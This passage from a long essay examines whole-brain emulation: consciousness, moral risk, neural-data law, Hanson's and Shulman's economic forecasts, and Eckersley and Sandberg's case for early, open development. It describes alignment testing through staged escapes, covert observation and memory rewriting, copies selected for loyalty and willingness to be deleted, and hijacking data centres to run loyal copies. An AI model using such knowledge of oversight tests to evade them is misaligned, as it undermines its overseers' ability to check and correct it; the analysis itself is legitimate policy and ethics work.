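A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many other substances that change how neurons behave. In the roundworm, these can modify every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing a single connection. An upload without this chemistry might have none of its donor's energy or patience, and might not want anything. Mandelbaum argues that without desires it might not even have beliefs, and would be a giant calculator that no one knew how to control. The fruit fly model provides some support for his view, because it did not capture the role of a cell type that seems to work through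 neuropeptides.

This is a strong objection to copying the connectome alone, but a weaker one to emulation in general, because modellers could add the chemistry. Mandelbaum replies that the necessary detail might lie far below the neuron, perhaps at single molecules, which would make the project hopeless for the foreseeable future. That may be true, but emulations lacking that detail would then behave wrongly, and tests could detect the errors.

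A useful test would put the emulation in situations that its builders didn't use to fit the model, where a statistical imitation is likely to fail. Carboncopies' stricter test, which compares internal activity as well as behaviour, would detect models that reproduce the right behaviour through the wrong internal processes. Testing a human emulation is harder because the original is dead. Researchers would need recordings from the donor's lifetime, and perhaps memories the donor had left with a trustee that the modellers had never seen. Better tests would require donors to hand over even more private information.

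The argument depends partly on what makes a mental state conscious. On one leading theory, a state is conscious if the mind has a thought about it. On another, it is conscious if its contents are available to processes such as reasoning and speech. Both theories make consciousness a matter of function, so software could in principle meet either condition. On a third theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, consciousness requires the particular biological machinery of a brain.

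Block's evidence includes an experiment in which people briefly see 12 letters in three rows. When asked to report all the letters, they manage only three or four, but they can also report three or four from whichever single row the experimenter then points to. Block concludes that they consciously see more than they can report, so consciousness can't simply be availability for report. Other philosophers dispute this reading, and Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory. If that theory is true, an emulation could pass every test of fidelity and feel nothing.

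Only one of Mandelbaum's two doubts therefore makes emulation morally safer. If the biological theory is right, emulations aren't conscious and can't be harmed. But if consciousness depends on function, early emulations that reproduce the brain's wiring but get its chemistry wrong may be conscious and badly disturbed, much like the damaged minds that Metzinger fears.

### Acting without an answer

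A regulator who can't tell whether an emulation suffers can still compare the consequences of each possible mistake. Suppose an emulated mouse has a 10% chance of being able to suffer. A painful experiment on it would then cause a tenth of the expected suffering of the same experiment on a real mouse. But researchers can restore the emulation and repeat the experiment 1,000 times at little extra cost. Those runs would together cause as much expected suffering as experimenting on 100 real mice. Philosophers would disagree about whether 1,000 identical runs contain 1,000 times the suffering of one. *Replication Ethics* (2017) deals with how much moral weight several emulations of one brain should have.

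Virtual painkillers would be worth using if there were a 10% chance that an emulation can suffer, and probably even at 1%. A ban would do much more harm, including delaying medical research, so justifying it takes a higher probability or far more emulations. This favours Sandberg's approach for a handful of emulated mice, but the case for Metzinger's grows as emulations become more capable and more numerous. A laboratory could start with an ethics committee's approval and a log of every run, then need a licence above a set number of runs. Human emulations should need a licence from the first run, because the possible harm is greater and might continue for as long as the hardware lasts.

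Who controls the hardware also matters. Chomanski borrows a definition on which one being is extremely vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. An emulation needs a computer, and whoever runs that computer can change or erase the emulation. Small children are nearly as dependent, but their dependence ends as they grow up.

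Chomanski tests whether this alone makes creating emulations wrong. He imagines a genie who can turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that a man named Balthasar gets a hidden device that can kill the child or alter its mind. It would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in one where everyone is cruel and selfish. Institutions wouldn't help in the cruel world because cruel people would run them. Real people fall in between, so whether accepting is permissible depends largely on the institutions that restrain them.

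He concludes that competing institutions would protect emulations better than a central monopoly. That follows from the definition, since anyone with several independent suppliers depends less on each. But competition protects only an emulation that can leave one host for another. An open release of its parameters would create many hosts, each with complete control of its own copy, and none of those copies could leave.

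### When safety tests do the harm

Even a regulator who knew that an emulation was conscious would face a conflict between protecting it and protecting everyone else. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with Emma, a fictional emulation built in 2080 by a company called OpenMind. The company must show that Emma is aligned, meaning that her goals are compatible with human values.

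Emma starts as an average of thousands of volunteers' brain scans and takes millions of subjective years to become coherent. OpenMind then tricks her into believing that she has escaped, to see what she does. If she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her and try again. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her values hold, and they train her not to reflect on those values. This stage takes just under two calendar years but lasts about 10 million subjective years, which is equivalent to running more than five million copies at human speed. Another 10 billion subjective years follow before full release.

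Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs her. OpenMind creates her to be useful, knowing what she will go through, and destroys many earlier versions. It makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It confines her, limits her abilities, makes her work without pay and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. She might also suffer in ways no human can imagine, so OpenMind would need to show that the list is complete.

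The company could answer that Emma's life is good on balance and that she would never have existed without the tests. Bradley and Saad doubt that businesses would pay to make her life good, just as most farmers don't pay to give their animals good lives. They also argue that a benefit doesn't cancel a wrong, and that happiness for later Emmas does nothing for those OpenMind has already deleted. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they can resolve these problems. Metzinger worries mainly about suffering that no one recognises, but Bradley and Saad's argument would apply even if everyone recognised it.

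Emma isn't quite a whole-brain emulation by the definition used here, because she doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. A faithful copy of one consenting adult, by contrast, would begin with coherent thoughts and settled values, so it shouldn't need millions of years of correction. The donor could also have agreed to some of the tests in advance, although it's doubtful that this agreement would bind the copy. The tests would still involve secret surveillance, confinement and staged escapes, because testing how someone behaves when they think nobody is watching requires deceiving them.

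In the story, OpenMind runs many of these tests because safety regulations require them. Strict regulation of emulations could therefore force developers to mistreat them. A regulator could reduce this mistreatment by requiring external limits, such as keeping the emulation off the internet, instead of repeated testing and rewriting of its mind. Confinement would still wrong an innocent person, but probably less than brainwashing would. Rules like this are also easier to write fairly now than later. Bradley and Saad point out that useful emulations are a long way off, so nobody yet has a financial reason to discount their interests.

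### What existing law covers

Current law protects people and some animals, but it mostly stops applying at the point where an emulation would begin. US federal rules on human research define a human subject as a living individual. A volunteer in the Stanford project would qualify and could stop taking part at any time without penalty, but a donor whose brain is examined under a microscope after death would not qualify. State laws on anatomical gifts let donors revoke a donation while they are alive, but relatives generally can't revoke it afterwards. Animal research law applies to live animals, so it doesn't cover a program.

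UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation in November 2025 on the ethics of neurotechnology, which it defines as technology that measures or alters the nervous system. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. The recommendation focuses on the person whose brain produces the data, so a government could use its principles to draft rules for donors but would need another source for rules on how to treat a running copy.

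Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete the brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The case shows that a court can enforce such a right against a foreign company, at least one that sells to local customers and holds the data itself.

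California and Colorado amended their privacy laws in 2024 to cover neural data, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The California and Colorado definitions refer to information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, which includes data from headsets and would include recordings from a living donor. A connectome is the most revealing file anyone could make of a brain, but it may fall outside both definitions because it maps structure rather than activity. Other privacy rules might cover it as health information, but many of those weaken or lapse when the person dies.

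Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. No court has had to decide whether an emulation counts as AI under these statutes, but it would be software. To be treated as a person, an emulation would have to convince a judge that it was not AI and, in Idaho, that it was not an inanimate object either. The absence of such a statute elsewhere doesn't give an emulation any rights. The EU AI Act protects people from AI systems but doesn't protect the systems themselves.

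### One donor and one public file

Maria, a hypothetical donor in California, agrees to let a nonprofit institute map her brain after her death and publish everything under a CC-BY licence, as Janelia did with the male fly. She names her brother to make decisions for her. Years after she dies, the institute publishes her connectome, her brain chemistry and a working model. A company in another country downloads the model and runs 50 copies as unpaid assistants. Her brother is appalled and wants the company to stop.

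| What he or Maria might try | Before publication | After the company runs copies |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the donation | Maria can, while she lives | No |
| Refuse new uses | Her brother can, if the agreement lets him | Only for data the institute has held back |
| Sue the institute | Yes, if it breaks the agreement | Yes, but it kept to the agreement |
| Make the company delete its copies | Not applicable | Only if a court can reach it and finds a law it has broken |
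| Let the emulation bring its own case | Not applicable | No established right to do so |

Maria's consent is the main obstacle. She agreed to a licence that permits commercial use, so the institute has done nothing wrong. The licence doesn't waive her privacy or publicity rights, but these may not help much. California lets heirs control some commercial uses of a dead person's name, voice or likeness, but only if these had commercial value, and most donors' don't. US health-privacy rules protect a dead patient's records for 50 years, but only when they are held by healthcare providers, insurers or their contractors. The Chilean ruling helps even less, because Girardi was alive, hadn't published his data and was dealing with the company that collected it.

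A living donor would have a stronger claim in Europe, where EU data-protection law includes a right to erasure. An organisation that has published personal data must also take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies about the erasure request. But the law has exceptions for research, and a company outside its reach could ignore the request.

Openness weakens the right to withdraw because withdrawal works only if every holder deletes the file. If each holder independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that all of them do is about 90% for ten approved laboratories, but about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 strangers. The institute also wouldn't know whom to ask. Removing Maria's name before publication wouldn't solve the problem, since a working model of her brain could tell anyone who she was.

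The copies may not be conscious. *Replication Ethics* takes it as obvious that unconscious copies would presumably have no ethical weight, which sounds right for the copies themselves. But an unconscious copy could still harm Maria's family by revealing what she knew about them. If the copies are conscious, her brother's complaint is far more serious. The biostasis survey makes a similar point about safety. The more someone believes that an emulation would be *them*, the more they should worry about who controls the computer.

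Under a better agreement, the institute would have released its papers, software and methods to everyone, but kept the connectome and the fitted model on its own machines and let outside researchers send in experiments. Those researchers would have taken longer to check the results, but her brother could have stopped new work with one instruction, unless someone had already stolen the file and put it online.

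Even that arrangement needs a time limit. If Maria's brother withdraws consent before the first run, the institute can delete a file. After the first run, on Sandberg's principle, he may be asking it to kill someone who remembers being his sister and who may object. The consent form should therefore give him a fixed period before the first run to withdraw everything. After that he could still forbid new copies, but the emulation should decide whether to delete an existing one, with an independent guardian if it can't speak for itself.

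## Forecasts of an economy of copied workers

A company would have a commercial reason to run 50 copies of one donor as unpaid assistants. Raising and training a human lawyer takes more than 20 years, but an emulated lawyer would start work already trained, and each further copy would cost only the hardware it runs on. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been studying since 1993 how this would affect wages and economic growth.

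Hanson gives his fullest forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that emulations, or "ems", are cheap to copy, that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them much, and that ems sell their work in competitive, lightly regulated markets. He assumes light regulation because it is the simplest starting point for analysis, not because he recommends it.

### Why wages would fall towards the cost of hardware

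Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more of her exist. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to cover its running costs and have a life she considers worth living. If wages are well above that level, she agrees even when the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware, so investors can fund copies and be repaid from the copies' earnings. Copying continues until wages fall to the lowest level she will accept. Even if other lawyers refuse to work for so little, wages stay low because she can supply as many lawyers as clients want.

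Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 human lawyers each earn $200,000 a year, that running an emulation costs $20,000 a year, and that the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples.

| Lawyers, human and emulated | Wage | Wage minus an emulation's running costs | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $200 million |
| 4,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $400 million |
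| 25,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $1 billion |
| 100,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $2 billion |

Copying lawyers is profitable until there are 100,000 of them. Each then earns 90% less than before the copying began, although lawyers as a group earn ten times more. Humans who need more than $40,000 a year to live would have left the profession when the number of lawyers reached 25,000. If hardware then became half as expensive, copying would resume until there were 400,000 lawyers earning $10,000 each.

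Talent would no longer earn much extra pay, since the best lawyer could be as plentiful as any other. The economist Bryan Caplan disliked much of the book in his review for Econlib, but he accepts this part. He calls the idea that population growth drives wages down to subsistence a colossal failure for biological humans, but thinks it finally works for minds that people can copy like software.

The argument depends on competition between lineages, each made up of the copies descended from one person. If one lineage did all the legal work in the example and limited its own numbers, it would do best to stop at 25,000 copies and clear $500 million a year. Hanson thinks that 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds would create enough competition to bring almost all wages within about a factor of four of hardware costs. In a 2016 review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*,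 Bayesian Investor asks whether this means 50% above subsistence or 1%. In the example, a factor of four separates $20,000 from $80,000, so the forecast is much firmer about the direction of wages than about how poor emulations would be.

### How fast output would grow, and who would own it

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts the growth forecast into a standard economic model. It covers any machine that can replace a worker, with emulation as one route:

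Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year. While humans do all the labour, output grows at

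(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year.

Once machines can do it, labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and its 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year.

Output would then double every 18 months. The number of machine workers would double about every ten months, because they would also keep getting cheaper. If people still insisted on humans for enough services to preserve a fifth of labour's contribution, output would double every 27 months and human wages would rise with it.

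*The Age of Em* predicts that the economy would double every few weeks, based on how quickly factories can reproduce their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates. In the earlier paper, Hanson used that trend to make a median prediction that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, though he stressed the uncertainty. Doubling still takes roughly two decades. The 45% figure is easier to defend because its assumptions are explicit, but they include that capital never wears out and that factories can produce it instantly.

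Either rate would mainly benefit people who own assets. Suppose somebody earns $50,000 in wages and $5,000 in dividends, then loses the wages. If the dividends grew with the economy at 45% a year, they would replace the lost income in a little over five years, but somebody without savings would never recover it. In 1994 Hanson therefore advised politicians to tax emulations and copying instead of banning them, and to compensate the losers. He admitted that, counting each copy separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

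### Groups of copies that accept deletion

Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would select for loyalty as well as low wages. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to serve the group's shared aims.

Such a group could save one member at her most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, because the hardware would never run a tired or distracted worker. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. An emulation that wanted to go on living would refuse both arrangements.

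When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage determines which emulations survive. In the lawyers' market, an ordinary emulation earns $20,000 and spends all of it on hardware. If a superorganism gets 25% more work from the same machine, it can pay up to $25,000. As it expands, it bids up the price of hardware until the ordinary emulation can't afford to run.

This selection argument works only if some of the first people scanned would accept deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He notes that the survey didn't ask about deleting one copy while others continue to exist. But a few willing volunteers would be enough, because market competition would favour copying them.

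Copies also have to remain loyal. Shulman proposes testing a saved mind exhaustively, then running copies of it and deleting each one before experience changes its values. The argument also assumes that wages are emulations' only means of support. With a guaranteed income or a right to hardware, ordinary emulations could survive, though as a shrinking share of the population.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that keeping values identical would sacrifice useful skills. Deleting a copy also deletes what it learned, and the skills of many specialised copies may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy that is best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also argued that contracts could achieve most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before copying that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for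 its hardware. Hanson accepted that copies trained for the same job would cooperate somewhat better, but he saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

The two forecasts are more alike than this exchange suggests. In *The Age of Em*, copies that last no more than a working day do most of the work, and the 1,000 most productive lineages earn most of the wages. The forecasts mainly disagree about whether large numbers of copies would stay loyal to one another. Hanson seems right that contracts could capture most of the productivity gains, but contracts help much less in war, where no court can enforce them.

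Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants in retaliation. People who value their own lives would be deterred. A superorganism would have less reason to be, because it could replace its losses from saved copies once it had rebuilt the hardware. In 1994 Hanson saw no clear military implications beyond the speed of the transition, because he considered soldiers with backups just another form of cheap labour. His view underestimates the problem, because deterrence depends on the other side caring about its losses.

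### What a national limit would cost

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson and Hughes (2007) argue about whether labour law could prevent this. James Hughes, a bioethicist, proposes limits on copying, a maximum working week of 50 hours and a rule that every emulation must spend at least 30% of its processing time on its own enrichment. Hanson responds with a hypothetical employer, John Smith, who needs 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year per emulation, but the legal wage is $100. Obeying the law would cost John $1 million a year, while running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies are unlikely to report him, and catching him might require inspecting every computer that could run an emulation efficiently.

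Hughes had already answered a more general version of this objection. He argued that many employers evade minimum-wage and safety laws today, and that the remedy is better enforcement, which technology should make cheaper. But both men agree that a wage rule would need global governance, or the work would move to "free wage zones".

The harm to a country from acting alone depends on what it restricts. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One bans emulations and grows at 4.3% a year, while the other allows them and grows at 45%. The second economy is 1.5 times as large after a year and nearly eight times as large after five. If it doubled every month instead, it would be about 4,000 times as large after one year. With 45% growth abroad, a parliament would have time to notice and repeal the ban, but with monthly doubling the country might lose its independence first. Shulman expects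 countries to either drop their restrictions or come under the influence of a less regulated power, possibly by force.

A failed ban could also make the transition more abrupt. Hanson argues that without a strong multilateral agreement, some country would eventually develop emulations anyway. Computers would be cheaper by then, so the hardware overhang would be larger.

Milder rules are easier to sustain than a ban or a tight cap on copies. In Hanson's model, growth depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, not on its current cost. If a country made emulations 10% more expensive to run, perhaps by requiring logs and a fund for lifetime care, its output would fall by about 10%. It would then stay roughly three months behind its rival, while a ban or tight cap would leave it further behind every year. Even the milder rule would need a matching charge on work done by foreign emulations, or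 local ones would lose their customers.

### When an agreement could hold

If enough computing power were limited to a few states, they could agree on a limit, provided that each preferred shared restraint to a race that everyone joined and that they could catch cheating quickly. Suppose inspectors needed six months to discover that one state was secretly running an emulation economy. At 45% growth, its economy would be about 23% larger than its partner's, and the partner could still respond with sanctions or by withdrawing from the agreement. If the economy doubled every month, it would be about 64 times as large, and nobody could punish the state for cheating.

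Shulman proposes using emulations as inspectors. Each state would supply copies to joint teams, which would run inside an open-source program that both sides could check for tampering. Team members could raise the alarm independently, but only through short public messages, and the states would regularly restore them from an earlier saved version so that they couldn't take secrets back to their own governments. This might work for enforcing limits on an existing emulation economy, but it can't help enforce a ban on creating the first emulations, because the inspectors would be emulations themselves.

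The agreement would also have to hold after states outside the small group of signatories enter the market. The first human emulation might fill a data centre, which would make it easy to find, but nobody would copy it for ordinary work because it would cost far more than an employee. Copying becomes profitable only once the hardware gets cheaper, and cheaper hardware is easier to hide. At Hanson's rate, the running cost would take about 29 years to fall from the lawyer's $20,000 a year to John Smith's $1, though an emulation economy might get there much sooner. States that enter the market later would need a reason to accept the limit, such as a share of the gains.

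Both forecasts assume that anyone who can pay for hardware can have it. A government that controlled the data centres could instead decide how many copies ran and what they earned. Hanson argues that limits on copying need strong global coordination and surveillance, which are hard to manage. Yet in his book he expects emulations to make strong central rulers more feasible, because leaders could run faster than their subjects and fill trusted posts with copies of themselves. Shulman suggests that a state could even assign a loyal copy to watch each resident, and could use these copies to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by a careers charity, also lists permanent totalitarianism among the worst outcomes. Political control could therefore stop wages from falling, but only by giving someone a great deal of power.

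### If other AI does the work first

Hanson's forecast depends on emulations arriving while human-like labour is still scarce. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability by then. In a talk about the book, Hanson said veteran AI researchers usually told him their field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, which implies a wait of two to four centuries. That estimate now looks far too slow, because a language model wrote the code that connected the fruit fly's wiring to *Super Mario 64* before anyone had emulated the fly.

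Neither author's argument depends entirely on brain emulation arriving before other kinds of AI. Hanson's growth model applies to any software that can replace a worker. According to *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, fully automating production would raise growth dramatically and reduce labour's share of income, though wages could rise or fall. In a LessWrong discussion, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a commenter who is evidently Shulman says emulation probably won't come first and that some of his points apply to other kinds of AI.

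Emulation would be easier to regulate, though, if ordinary AI could do the lawyer's work for $5,000 a year, because nobody would then pay $20,000 to run an emulation of her. People might still want emulations for research, or to preserve somebody they loved, but a country that banned copying them for work would lose almost no output. It could keep that ban without other countries' agreement, and the pressure to deregulate would fall on its rules for AI instead.

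## Eckersley and Sandberg's proposal to emulate early and in the open

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that waiting to develop brain emulation may make it less safe. People who want to ban or pause the research usually assume that waiting makes it safer. Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, more tentatively, that researchers should work towards emulation with open scientific methods and open-source software. Computer security plays a large part in their argument, perhaps because Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

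Eckersley and Sandberg's case for starting early rests on which of the necessary technologies matures last, and their case for openness on whether owners can keep control of their computers. The two cases are connected because how easily someone could steal the computing power for an emulation depends a great deal on when emulation arrives.

### Which technology arrives last

A human emulation needs hardware that can run the model, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into something that works. Whichever matures last sets the date:

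arrival = max(hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios from this rule. In each one, computing power follows a curve based on historical data and levels off as it approaches a limit. Large-scale scanning research begins within 30 years and takes roughly a decade. Neuroscience research starts at the same time, but how long it takes is much less predictable. The hardware budget ranges from $1 million to $1 billion. Emulation arrives by 2064 in half of the scenarios where it arrives at all.

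| Last to arrive | Share of scenarios | What it would probably look like |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | Years of working animal emulations, then a few human ones at $1 million to $1 billion each |
| Neuroscience | 35% | Little visible progress, then a sudden breakthrough and possibly a great many emulations |
| Scanning | 8% | Possibly many emulations, but all copied from a few people |

Eckersley and Sandberg prefer emulation to arrive while computers are still slow, because its effects would then be more gradual. If a laboratory had emulated a mouse convincingly but could not yet afford the hardware for a human, governments and everyone else would also have some warning that human emulation was coming.

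The percentages are not very reliable. Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, and its results change with the data and assumptions. When he used an older dataset on computing, neuroscience came last in 51% of scenarios and hardware in 32%. When he replaced the levelling curve with a plain exponential, hardware usually came last again and the median date moved to 2115.

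The model also complicates the advice to be early, because an early date doesn't guarantee a gradual start. In its scenarios, emulation tends to arrive sooner when it is limited by scanning or neuroscience than when it is limited by hardware. If brains turn out to be simple to simulate, emulation could arrive early but at a time when far more computing power is available than it requires. How gradual the start is depends on the gap between the year when hardware becomes good enough and the year when researchers know what to run on it.

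### One emulation per machine, or a thousand

That gap produces a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term for AI. Sandberg explained the mechanism earlier in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, and noted that it also applies to brain emulations.

Suppose a $1 million machine can first run one emulation at human speed in 2060, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If researchers already know how to build an emulation by then, a company with $1 billion of hardware can start with 1,000. If the last piece of neuroscience takes until 2080, computing power per dollar will have doubled ten times, and each new $1 million machine can run 1,024 emulations. The same $1 billion would then buy enough hardware to run about a million emulations on the first day.

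The company could use the extra power for speed instead, as long as the work of simulating a brain divides well among processors. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person would live through a year in less than nine hours. If a government took six months to pass an emergency law, the emulation would have 500 subjective years to prepare for it.

Both worlds have a thousand emulations per machine by 2080, but in the first, people have had 20 years to get used to emulations. This is the core of the objection to a research moratorium that doesn't cover hardware, because the ban stops knowledge from advancing while the machines keep improving. The table shows the effect of a 20-year ban if it delays the knowledge by the full 20 years.

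| Knowledge ready without a ban | Arrival and emulations per $1 million, without a ban | Arrival and emulations per $1 million, with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2060, one | 2060, one |
| 2060 | 2060, one | 2080, about 1,000 |
| 2080 | 2080, about 1,000 | 2100, about 1 million |

In the top row, the ban doesn't change the date or the number of emulations, because everyone was waiting for hardware. But it removes 20 years in which people could have watched animal emulations work and scanned a variety of donors. In the other rows, the ban makes emulation arrive later and much more abruptly. Metzinger's proposed moratorium would run until 2050, or 24 years from now. At the same rate of improvement, each machine could run about 4,000 times as many emulations by then.

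A government could also try to slow hardware. Sandberg thought in 2010 that this would be very hard, partly because few people would pay for extensive protection against a breakthrough that seemed unlikely. He also asked who would want to slow Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing. Slowing hardware would be even harder now that the AI industry is spending so much on chips.

The argument is weaker against other kinds of regulation. A hardware overhang is dangerous only if people are allowed to run as many emulations as the hardware supports, so a licence that limits the number of running copies could keep the start gradual even when the hardware could support millions. The limit would be difficult to enforce, because hardware that runs a thousand emulations in a cupboard is harder for a regulator to find than a data centre that runs one.

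Waiting could also be useful if governments spent the time writing good laws. Bradley and Saad point out that nobody yet has a financial reason to discount the interests of emulations, which favours writing the laws early. But politicians rarely spend 20 years preparing for something that shows no sign of arriving, and a ban would prevent most of the visible progress that might persuade them to act. A working mouse emulation would probably advance the legislation more than a decade of conferences would.

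*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations would pass dangerous capabilities to AI developers, a separate reason to stop that the overhang doesn't address. In 2010 Sandberg counted a similar leak as a probable benefit, since he feared that AI would stall for decades and then arrive suddenly on very cheap hardware. If emulation research supplied the missing insights earlier, the hardware of the day would limit AI. That reasoning is much weaker now, because AI has since advanced in public, on the most expensive hardware its developers could buy. Emulation research isn't needed to prevent a late and sudden breakthrough.

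### Scanning people before anyone can run them

Eckersley and Sandberg add that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. It also seems to contradict their preference for a gradual start.

The contradiction mostly disappears if we distinguish the number of people scanned from the number of copies. Suppose that dozens of institutions have scanned the brains of 10,000 donors by the time somebody works out how to run a scan. The first emulations can then include people with many different values and loyalties, and no single institution controls them all. If scanning is the last obstacle, the first laboratory to overcome it may have only one usable scan, and every emulation in the world could be a copy of that person. Hanson's competitive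 labour market needs about 1,000 scanned people, while a world with one template would be close to the superorganisms Shulman describes.

The two pieces of advice are compatible only if scanning comes first, then neuroscience, then hardware. If neuroscience comes last, the world still gets a variety of emulated people, but it also gets a hardware overhang, so millions of copies of them might arrive at once.

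Cost is a more serious problem. At $100 billion per human connectome, scanning 10,000 donors would cost about ten times what the world produces in a year. Nobody would pay even a small fraction of that for files that no one could run. Preserving the brains and scanning them later would be far cheaper, but the world would still have to wait for the scans. Early scanning would also make the problem of consent worse, since donors would be agreeing to uses that might be decades away.

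### When open code makes emulation safer

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if property rights in computing power are essentially enforceable. If computing power is easy to steal, they expect emulation to be more destabilising for relations between states.

If emulations existed, computer hardware would be the main source of both labour and military strength. Imagine two countries, each with enough computers for 10 million emulations. Bombing a factory destroys it, but a hacker who takes over a data centre gets it intact and can replace the emulations inside with loyal copies. If one country could do this to all of the other's hardware, it would have 20 million emulations within a day and its rival would have none. Each would therefore have a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a war. One of the paper's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins",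 as quoted by a poster in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum.

Security also determines what openness does. The table gives the likely result of each combination.

| | Computers are secure | Computers are easy to break into |
|---|---|---|
| **Open methods and code** | Many groups can check the work and run emulations on hardware they own | Anyone who can hijack a computer has something powerful to run on it |
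| **Closed methods and code** | One developer may keep a monopoly | The best thieves get both the code and the hardware |

Eckersley and Sandberg think openness is the better choice if computers can be secured. A criminal with the public code could then run only as many emulations as they can pay for, and several countries could develop the technology at about the same pace. If computers can't be secured, they think openness may be more dangerous. They point to arguments that computers can be secured, so they lean towards open development.

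Closed development isn't safe on the right-hand side either, because if the computers holding the secret code are easy to break into, the strongest attackers will get it anyway. Openness still increases the danger by adding attackers. Suppose three intelligence agencies could steal closed code, 1,000 groups could use public code, and each agency or group has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The annual risk is then about 0.3% with closed code and 63% with open code. The real difference should be smaller, because most of the 1,000 groups would be weaker than an intelligence agency and outside defenders could also study public code.

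The proposal would open the methods and software without requiring anyone to publish a scanned person, which is close to the arrangement that would have protected Maria. An attacker with a hijacked data centre and the best public emulation software would still need a brain scan to run, so a regulator could concentrate on guarding a small number of files. Laboratories can keep a scan on storage that has no internet connection, at least until they want to run it. Keeping scans private makes open code less dangerous than an open release of everything, though one theft would be enough to defeat this protection.

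The record on whether open code is more secure is mixed. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, became public in the same month as Eckersley and Sandberg's paper. The flaw had been there for two years, even though anyone could read the code. Once people knew about it, though, thousands of organisations could inspect the repair themselves. seL4, the core of an operating system, is a better argument for optimism. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. The proof covers several thousand lines and assumes that the hardware works properly. It shows that very secure software is possible, but a data centre runs many millions of lines, and the proof doesn't show whether anyone would pay to write all of them that way.

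### Is hardware still likely to come last?

The 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations a second if a network of simple spiking neurons was enough, and 10^22 if the model had to follow the electrical behaviour of each cell in detail. It projected that $1 million would buy the first level of computing power in 2019 and the second in 2033.

Computing has improved enormously, but it hasn't kept to that schedule. A leading GPU performs one or two thousand trillion low-precision operations a second and costs perhaps $30,000 to $40,000. Reaching 10^18 a second would take 500 to 1,000 of them, or very roughly $25 million. Even this understates the hardware needed, because processors also have to exchange data. The Fudan simulation ran on thousands of GPUs and was still far slower than a real brain.

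The next table is based on a scenario in which computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years until 2060, when researchers learn how to emulate a human. That date would fit the Allen Institute's forecast of a few decades.

| Detail needed | Hardware for one emulation in 2026 | In 2060 | Emulations per $1 million in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking neurons | $25 million | about $190 | about 5,000 |
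| Detailed electrical behaviour | $250 billion | about $1.9 million | about half of one |

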